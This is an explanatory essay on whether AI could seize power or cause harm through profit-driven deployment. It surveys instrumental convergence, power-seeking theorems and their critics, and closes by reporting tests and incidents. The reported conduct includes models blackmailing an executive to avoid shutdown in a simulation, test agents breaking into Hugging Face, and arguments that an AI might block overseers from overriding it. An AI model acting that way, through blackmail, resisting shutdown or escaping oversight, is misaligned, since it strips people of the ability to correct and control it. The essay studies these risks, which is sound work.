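# Could AI seize power for its own ends, or is harm likelier to come from the pursuit of profit?

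## The two accounts of how AI could endanger civilisation

Researchers, company executives and critics of the technology industry disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could do lasting damage to civilisation, and those who think it could disagree about how. There are two main accounts. In the first, an AI system comes into conflict with humanity because power over the world would help it achieve its goal, whatever that is. In the second, companies build and sell AI for profit while other people bear the harm, which grows until society can no longer absorb it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Both accounts mostly concern AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions towards an objective, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision.

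Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online. The agent will do better with the administrator's password and spare servers, and it cannot do the job at all if somebody switches it off. Nobody told it to collect passwords or stay switched on, yet both help with the task. On the first account, similar reasoning would lead a far more capable system to take control of whatever it could, including from people who might interfere. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes the fear that an AI smarter than its makers could "eventually find us an obstacle to its goals".

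In the second account, AI does harm through the pursuit of profit, as leaded petrol did. Refiners added lead to petrol for decades because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. They made a profit and drivers' engines ran better, while everyone who lived near a road breathed the lead. Nobody in the trade had set out to poison them. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) lists leaded petrol with asbestos and climate change among the technological problems that humanity has found hard to handle. He also grants that for each such case there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame, so anyone defending the second account has to explain why AI would be one of the exceptions.

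### Goals, intelligence and costs to others

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to endow a library will both find money useful, even if neither cares about money for its own sake. The first account depends on the claim that AI agents with very different final goals would likewise share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence. An agent that protects or strengthens itself as a means to a goal shows instrumental self-interest, a term that doesn't imply the agent has feelings or a wish to live.

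Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the first account in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They ask whether the chess program Stockfish can want anything, and answer that this is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what we should predict a machine will do, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines do become conscious. The dictionary answer seems good enough for Stockfish, since a human opponent does well to expect winning moves from it whether or not it is conscious. It is less clearly good enough for a system acting in the wider world, where no rulebook defines winning.

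Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The standard illustration comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In O'Connell's version (*For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, 2026), a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human mind, to make as many paper clips as it can. The AI converts all available matter, including living things, into paper clips and the machinery for making them. It follows the instruction exactly, but the company wanted paper clips within limits that it never wrote down and that the AI's goal did not include. O'Connell calls the story deliberately absurd and says that he never believed it.

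The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom also named, holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. It is meant to answer many readers' objection that anything so clever would see that maximising paper clips is stupid. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, which does not determine what the goal is. If a chess program's scoring is reversed so that being checkmated counts as success, the same kind of search will look for ways to lose. But the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, and leaves open which ones developers will produce. Engineers train current systems on human writing and human approval, which may make some goals much likelier than others, so one can accept the thesis and still think a paper-clip maximiser very improbable.

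The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the paper-clip story confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026). He is closer to Bostrom here than he may seem, because if intelligence brings no particular goal with it, it brings no drive to dominate either. The first account does not depend on such a drive, since in it an AI seeks power as a useful means to its other goals.

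The second account's main idea is the externality, an economic term for a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it, as the lead fell on people who lived by the road. Misalignment is defined by comparing an AI system with the intentions of its developers and users, not those of the general public. An AI agent that raises its owner's profits exactly as the owner wishes is therefore well aligned, even if the result is ruinous for everybody else. Bostrom's story has elements of both accounts, because the AI runs out of control but a company gave the order, presumably to sell paper clips.

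### Incident, loss of control, takeover, extinction, disempowerment

People who argue about whether AI is "dangerous" often have different outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What happens | Are people alive? | Can people still put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging incident | An AI system causes real harm, and the harm stays limited | Yes, though some may die | Yes |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop AI systems | Yes, at least at first | No |
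| Takeover | AI systems gain lasting control over humanity | Perhaps | No |
| Extinction | Every human being dies | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | People lose influence step by step as institutions come to need them less, with no seizure of power | Yes | Less and less |

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident was damaging, but according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Loss of control also does not always mean that AI takes over. A self-copying program that nobody can delete is out of control, as an invasive weed is, but does not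 govern anyone.

An AI could also take over without causing extinction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes the bad ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, an AI first cures most diseases and ends poverty. It then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, building around the human population, before it kills people with biological weapons. If it had stopped at the factories, there would have been a takeover but no extinction. Disasters short of extinction also vary widely. Nielsen distinguishes events that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people from those that kill everyone, but notes that war or the breakdown of infrastructure might turn the first kind into the second.

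Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the five to put a date on because it has no clear starting point. In *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, Landymore (2026) reports the worry that people are increasingly ceding their thinking and decision-making to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, may have had something similar in mind when he wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". But the same post, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, also contains a warning that humanity could lose control of an AI that improves itself without constraint. Such a sudden loss of control would call for different precautions from a gradual one.

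Mixing different dangers together also makes estimates of the risk hard to compare. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios found that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker. These ranges overlap but refer to different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

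The distinction between extinction and takeover matters for the most common reply to the first account, which is that an AI would not destroy the people who supply its electricity, chips and repairs. Stock (2026), who does not believe in the doomsday scenarios, argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that a future AI would have no need to rid the world of people because they are so useful to it. This counts against extinction but not against takeover. If the reply is correct, the AI has a reason to keep alive at least enough people to do the work, but it could still rule them, as kings ruled the peasants who grew their food.

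### The questions on which the dispute turns

The first account depends on three claims. An AI would have reason to seek power, any need for people to keep it running would not restrain it, and it could succeed against governments, companies and a public that would resist. The account fails if the first or last claim is clearly false. An AI's need for people is less decisive, because an AI that needs them today may not need them later, and because the need may rule out killing them without ruling out controlling them.

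The second account is that the pursuit of profit could do the harm even if AI systems have no goals of their own and do roughly what their owners ask. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI is about to act on its own motives, but it includes the reminder that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

The two accounts could both be true. Showing that AI won't seize power for its own ends would leave open whether the pursuit of profit could endanger civilisation. Nielsen complains that people who find it implausible that an AI would escape human control go on to dismiss the whole danger. He thinks the basic problem is the power that such systems confer, whether people or machines wield it. His main example is a doomsday cult that asks an AI to design a virus. This is deliberate misuse and belongs to neither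 account, although a company's haste to sell the system might have put it within the cult's reach.

Nielsen also suggests that the pursuit of profit may produce the agents that the first account describes. Critics of that account say that nobody will build machines with aims and interests of their own. He replies that investors will pay for them, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work "better" when they can act on their own initiative, and the market offers no equal reward for making them safe.

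### The public argument in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". The news site Zeteo published two opposing essays in response. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published on 15 September, claims that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. This claim covers only extinction, the most severe outcome, and applies to any developer who uses those techniques. He adds that a weaker claim, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. He then asks why companies with such worries do not simply stop, so his essay concerns firms as well as the technology.

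The technology critic Paris Marx answered a day later in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), doubting that the industry can be trusted to say where its technology is heading. Marx argues that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Big Technology disputes the claim that the warnings are marketing. It argues that warnings of extinction invite pauses and hearings just when the companies need growth to justify their valuations, so as marketing they would be "a massive failure". The companies' motives for issuing a warning do not determine whether it is true.

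In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik blames people more broadly. He argues that the systems behind the recent hacking episodes were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then looked away. He notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in. He cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. Hiltzik thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way, such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres. He does not separate blame from control, though a firm may be wholly to blame for a system that it can no longer stop.

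Andrew Rogoyski, who helped to set up an institute for people-centred AI at the University of Surrey, argues in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* that AI depends on humanity. It needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips, technicians and long supply chains, all of them scarce and often fragile. A true superintelligence might therefore recognise that it is "codependent on humanity, at least for the foreseeable future", and that wrecking its own industrial support would be self-defeating. Rogoyski worries more about limited systems that have access to critical infrastructure and pursue narrow objectives, and about companies that dismiss workers long before AI can replace them. He does not rule out AI gaining control, but writes that it would most likely do so through influence, by misleading people, manipulating institutions and redirecting human effort.

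Pinker and Alexander had the longest of these exchanges. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and explained himself on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), whose subtitle grants that the dangers of AI are real but adds that "doomerism may be counterproductive". The dangers he has in mind include bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied on 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), that his argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been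 more capable than the last, and he sees no compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human ability. Pinker published a much longer reply on 23 November.

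## Why an AI with almost any goal might seek power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of instrumental convergence in 2008, starting with a robot that plays chess. He predicted that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it win. Omohundro described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so his account left room for designers to prevent them.

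Bostrom stated the claim in general form in 2012. He named five instrumental goals that he expected very different agents to share: self-preservation, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. Keeping the same final goal is the least obvious of these. If someone changes the goal of an AI that makes paper clips, the world will probably end up with fewer paper clips, so an AI that judges the change by its present goal has a reason to prevent it. Bostrom argued that achieving these instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Most of the later dispute is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

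### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the idea into a complete argument for catastrophe. He holds that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful enough, and enough like agents, to matter.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Making such systems aligned will be much harder than making misaligned ones that still look good enough to deploy.
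4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each of the six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get the probability of the conclusion. Someone who gave each premise 80 per cent would put the conclusion at about 26 per cent, so moderate doubt about every premise can lower the result as much as strong doubt about one.

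Such systems must also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, an understanding of their own position. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes this as planning with models that represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A chess program that knows only the board can't plan to acquire a second computer, even if one would help it win.

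Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with most goals, misaligned systems will tend to seek it, and developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives an AI no reason to want power. Carlsmith tries not to assume that an AI maximises a mathematical utility function. Most attempts to prove or refute instrumental convergence do, because without some such assumption it is hard to calculate what an agent with an unknown goal would do.

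### A shutdown button and n other outcomes

Suppose an AI agent can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose any one of n other outcomes. To predict which it will prefer, an observer who knows nothing about the agent's final goal draws a utility for each of the n + 1 outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. An outcome's utility is a number for how well it serves the goal.

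Two draws from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being equal, so exactly one outcome has the highest utility. Every outcome's utility is drawn in the same way, so with n alternatives to shutdown, each outcome has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the best. The agent therefore does better by staying on unless shutdown happens to be the best outcome, which gives staying on a probability of n/(n + 1) of being the better choice. That probability is a half with one alternative to shutdown, three quarters with three, and 99 per cent with 99.

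The example draws every utility from the same distribution, so it assumes that an AI is no likelier to value shutdown than any other outcome. But developers try to make AIs accept shutdown on request. Suppose their training makes shutdown the top-ranked outcome in 95 per cent of cases and leaves the utilities random in the rest. With 99 alternatives, the probability that staying on is better falls from 99 per cent to about 5 per cent. Adding a million more alternatives would barely change that figure, because it depends almost entirely on how often the training works.

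Independent draws also exclude goals under which many outcomes are equally good. An agent whose only task is to keep a website online has no preference among thousands of futures in which the site stays up. The example also assumes that the agent loses nothing by staying on and can then reach any outcome it likes, but in practice operators may resist.

### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general result of the same kind. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At each step an agent is in one of a finite number of states and takes an action that moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A policy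 is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward. The paper holds the environment fixed and examines what optimal policies have in common as the rewards vary.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Take a state s and a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. Let V be the total discounted reward that an agent starting from s collects if it acts optimally. The power of s is then

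POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V − R(s)] over many reward functions.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

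The averages depend on which reward functions are included, and a distribution that always rewarded shutdown would give the shutdown state the most power. The paper's main results therefore rely on counting instead. For any reward function, the count covers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then, under certain conditions on the environment, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the action with fewer options with one that favours the action with more, obtained by swapping some of the rewards.

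For agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run, most shufflings of the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The paper's example is Pac-Man, where the game stops for good on a single screen if a ghost kills the player. Staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run patterns within reach, so most ways of rewarding the game's states favour it, even though most of those ways look nothing like the real scoring.

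*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency gets stronger as the number of options grows. The earlier proof guaranteed only that at least half of the shufflings favour avoiding shutdown. In a small environment where the agent can remain in any of three other states, the 2022 paper raised this to at least three quarters, as in the shutdown example with n = 3. It suggests that in Pac-Man, dying at once is optimal for perhaps one reward function in a million.

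These results answer the objection that only a human-like lust for power could make a machine seek it, but they don't describe any particular machine. Turner and colleagues point out that the theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. They add in a footnote that some of the shuffled reward functions may be much likelier than others to arise in practice. They also conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, but they had no formal account of when seeking power, in their sense, takes it away from anyone else.

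### What random desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis under assumptions that favour it. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and grants that it has desires and that these are effectively random. He thinks both assumptions are questionable, since most technology works without wanting anything, and an AI trained for a task seems likelier to want to do that task than something else entirely. He then asks what rationality alone would lead Sia to do.

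An agent with random desires that faces a single choice between two acts, with nothing left to decide afterwards, is equally likely to favour either act. The shutdown example is different because the agent makes a second choice after staying on. If staying on instead led to one of the n outcomes by chance, the agent would have to compare the utility of shutdown with the average utility of the other outcomes. If the distribution of utilities is symmetrical about its mean, staying on would then be better exactly half the time, however large n is. So having many possible futures makes staying on attractive only when the agent can choose among them later.

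Gallow does find three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results mixes good ones with bad, so its expected utility usually lies near the middle, while an act with one certain result is more often either the best or the worst available. In one of his examples, with three acts, the most predictable has about a 38 per cent chance of being chosen and the least predictable about 29 per cent. This bias may make an agent less likely to pursue some items on Bostrom's list, since an agent that makes itself cleverer can't easily foresee what it will do next.

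Another bias is towards keeping an AI's present desires, as Bostrom expected. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a prize each day, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. It will probably wait on the first day, because only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting. But Gallow shows that a bias towards having choices differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and faces the same decision again each time it survives. All else being equal, random desires make it more likely to start by playing roulette, because that path includes more decisions.

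He also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Similarly, a bias might make Sia somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but that wouldn't make extermination likely. He concludes that the biases alone don't support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

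Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that most of Gallow's paper concerns single decisions, while a dangerous AI would make a long series of them. This is a fair answer to his fifty-fifty result, but not to the Russian roulette case, which involves a series of decisions and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the later choices.

### Which options give more power

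Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends what is right in the thesis against objections from Gallow and another philosopher, David Thorstad, who criticised the theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney pictures an agent moving through a decision tree, in which some branches are its own choices and others are matters of chance. Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from the first.

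His agent maximises expected utility, and its final goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and more, the agent is strictly more likely to take it. If the wider set extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1 and would run at least a small risk to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power may come close to meeting this stronger condition when it helps with any goal. Survival nearly always meets at least the weaker one, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

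Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. To cover these choices, Tarsney widens the definition of power so that one set of lotteries can count as larger than another even when the two involve different outcomes. The tendency towards power still holds, but in a weaker form. He then proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

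His proof uses two kinds of control. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible should rule out the terrible one, which guarantees a perfect result, because the other option would leave a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. An agent that values only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let an observer predict the choice without knowing what the agent values.

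This difficulty shrinks as control becomes more complete. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, including both the striking out and the boosting. No agent will ever have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change. He therefore thinks that convergence is more informative about an AI with a good chance of dominating the world than about one among many rivals, for which grabbing power would be risky and would mean giving up other things it wanted. An agent may also pass up near-absolute power if its prospects are already very good or if gaining that power would require very large sacrifices.

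One agent can have power in this sense without others having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so obliging that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and won't give way. Whether an AI and humanity would conflict like this depends on what the AI wants.

### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

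Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: such agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

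Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds for him and money. He also pursues money, in that he hopes for his monthly salary. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent might likewise find power useful and still refuse to take it from humanity. Carlsmith's argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad says no one has established.

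He makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that it concerns the wrong claim. The theorem gives agents a reason to avoid shutdown, which would help to explain why nobody could stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why an AI would try. An agent with more power in the theorem's sense is better placed to achieve its goals, which could include benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. Turner and colleagues are themselves cautious about what power-seeking does to other agents, which supports this objection.

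He then objects to the reliance on counting states. Suppose that developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most shufflings of the rewards. Similarly, in the shutdown example, if there were three outcomes in the outside world and 97 in Dreamland, an agent with random utilities would prefer the outside world only 3 per cent of the time. Anyone who accepts the count must therefore accept that developers could tame an AI by giving it a Dreamland to enter. One could reply that a clever agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, but that concedes that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do.

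The second answer is surely the right one, and it weakens the theorems as forecasts. Clark gives another argument that an agent would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, and this one doesn't rely on counting. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early means that less of it gets done. This follows from the goal itself, whatever other goals the agent might have had. Dreamland is no more attractive to such an agent, since counting sheep there wouldn't help it keep a website online, for example. People build AI agents to carry out tasks in the world, so many of their goals will be of this kind. But Clark grants that his argument gives only the direction of the incentive, and that nobody can predict what an agent will do without also knowing its size.

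Thorstad's remaining objection is that reshuffled versions of an agent's values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. An agent acts on the values it has, even if a reshuffled version would favour something terrible. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he never came close to having those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her creates many more swaps that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Whether an AI could easily have had dangerous values depends on how it acquires its values, which in practice means its training.

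### How training could produce the wrong goal

Nearly any AI will be misaligned to some degree. Thorstad gives the example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which threatens nobody. The argument requires an agent that cares far too little about humanity losing its power, or cares so much about something else that achieving it would outweigh the loss. Two familiar accounts describe how training might produce such a goal.

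The first is reward mis-specification. Developers can't write down everything they value, so they reward a substitute that is easier to measure, and the system finds a way to score well without doing what they wanted. One agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same failure in a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

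In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matched its reward only during training, even if the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were plenty of them, and where there were fewer it kept chopping at full speed until it had caused deforestation.

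Thorstad doesn't think failures like these will grow into catastrophic ones. The agents in the examples were very simple, whereas language models learn from text on nearly every human subject and understand a great deal about what people value. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects broader training to leave fewer situations in which a goal can generalise badly.

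This is good evidence that current models would not misread an instruction in the way Russell's story describes. It is weaker evidence about what they would do, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. Thorstad himself reports the worry that a system that wished to disempower humanity would gain nothing by telling anyone. What an AI agent does when the acceptable route is slow or blocked is better evidence than its answers to hypothetical questions, and there is now a record of such behaviour, both in tests and outside them.

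Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose work Clark summarises, bring training into the formal argument by considering only goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. They argue that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This narrows the gap that Thorstad found between shuffled goals and goals that an AI might really have. It doesn't close the gap, because training also makes some goals in the set much likelier than others, and researchers would have to measure how much likelier.

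### How much power is worth having

Even an agent with a bad goal might want only a moderate amount of power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, the account he thinks best is that an act promotes a goal if it serves the goal better than some alternative. Seizing extreme power would then have to serve the goal better than acquiring a modest amount, and he thinks it generally doesn't. An agent might also do better by working directly on its task than by gathering power that might be useful later. In Gallow's example, an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and taking over the world would delay the delivery.

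Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that whether an AI would seek power depends on whether its goal has a limit. Unlike "have fun tonight", "maximize pleasure" has no limit in space or time, and more resources always allow more of it. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI systems with open-ended goals. They also argue that an AI able to do many things at once could gather power while working directly on its task, just as people who know they need water to live also look after their health in other ways.

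A simple calculation shows how much the type of goal matters. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it gains full control of the world, 0 if it tries and fails, and u if it doesn't try. If p is the chance of success, an agent that maximises expected utility will try when p is greater than u. The milk-fetching agent already expects to do almost perfectly, so its u might be 0.99, and it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of success. An agent whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and which runs a single factory, might have a u of 0.001, so a 1 in 500 chance would be enough. If trying also lowers the agent's utility by c, because it dislikes seizing power or for some other reason, it will try only when p is greater than u + c. With c = 1, it would not try even if success were certain.

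Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect the downsides of seizing power to be small for an AI that is sufficiently superior to people, because it would find it easy to disempower them. Gallow objects to this kind of reasoning because a downside is anything the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the downsides are small already assumes something about the AI's desires. Being able to disempower people easily raises the AI's chance of success (p), but it doesn't determine how large the downsides (c) are, so an AI could be certain of winning and still decide that they outweigh the gains.

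The two sides even disagree about whether people would seize power over the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following Carlsmith, think many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Thorstad thinks most would find world domination unappealing. Neither side gives evidence, and history offers no good test, since nobody has ever been able to seize and keep control of the whole world safely.

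An AI's behaviour could come from a jumble of habits triggered by different situations, as much human behaviour does, rather than from maximising anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work would have to be able to plan, and that a planner will notice when power would help. They add that the habits may include a tendency to gather power if training rewarded it. Such an agent could be dangerous even if it behaved inconsistently, though it would also be much harder to predict.

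### The version that survives

Goal Realization is hard to deny for survival, resources and freedom of action, as long as "a wide range of goals" doesn't mean all goals. Goal Pursuit is plausible for agents that carry out long tasks, because an agent that loses access or electricity halfway through will fail. These agents will have some reason to protect their ability to continue, though it may be too weak to outweigh an instruction to stop. Neither the theorems nor the argument from misalignment establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for AI agents in general.

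A conditional version of the claim survives. An AI agent that plans well, has an open-ended goal and cares too little about what people would lose has good reason to take control from them if it has a realistic chance of nearly complete success. Needing people's labour would be a further reason against doing so, or a reason to wait. This is much narrower than the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, because it depends on what training puts into the agent and on how strong its rivals are. It is still a serious claim if developers can't check those conditions before they deploy a system. Tarsney, who takes no position on how hard alignment will be, says that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

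Caring about people might not entirely remove an AI's incentive to seek power. Clark considers an AI that aims at human welfare and is certain that it has the right goal and pursues it well. Killing people would defeat its purpose, but stopping its overseers from ever overriding it need not harm anyone. Even if losing the power to override it makes the overseers worse off, they are few, so their loss counts for little in the total welfare of the population. The incentive reverses if the AI thinks it may be mistaken and expects its overseers to correct it, because their power to intervene then helps it achieve its goal. Clark accepts that people dispute how many AI systems would be so sure of themselves. If some were, they could have a reason to take control of humanity while keeping everyone alive and well.

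## What AI agents have done in tests and in real incidents

Whether an AI agent would try to take power from people depends largely on what it learned in training, and theorems can't settle that. In 2025, two groups published experiments in which an agent could keep itself running against the wishes of the people in charge. A year later, agents being tested attacked real organisations. The experiments and the attacks both bear on whether agents act in their own interest as a means to other goals, though an agent can do the same thing for quite different reasons.

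### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", the better known of the two experiments, in June 2025. As VentureBeat reported, the researchers placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could read email and act without asking anyone. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

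These figures don't estimate how often an agent in an ordinary office would turn to blackmail. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), a researcher named Gomez later gave ten models one such option, an independently run channel for escalating the problem, and the rate of blackmail fell from 38.73 per cent to 1.21 per cent. Apparently, most of the models that would otherwise have resorted to blackmail complained instead when they could.

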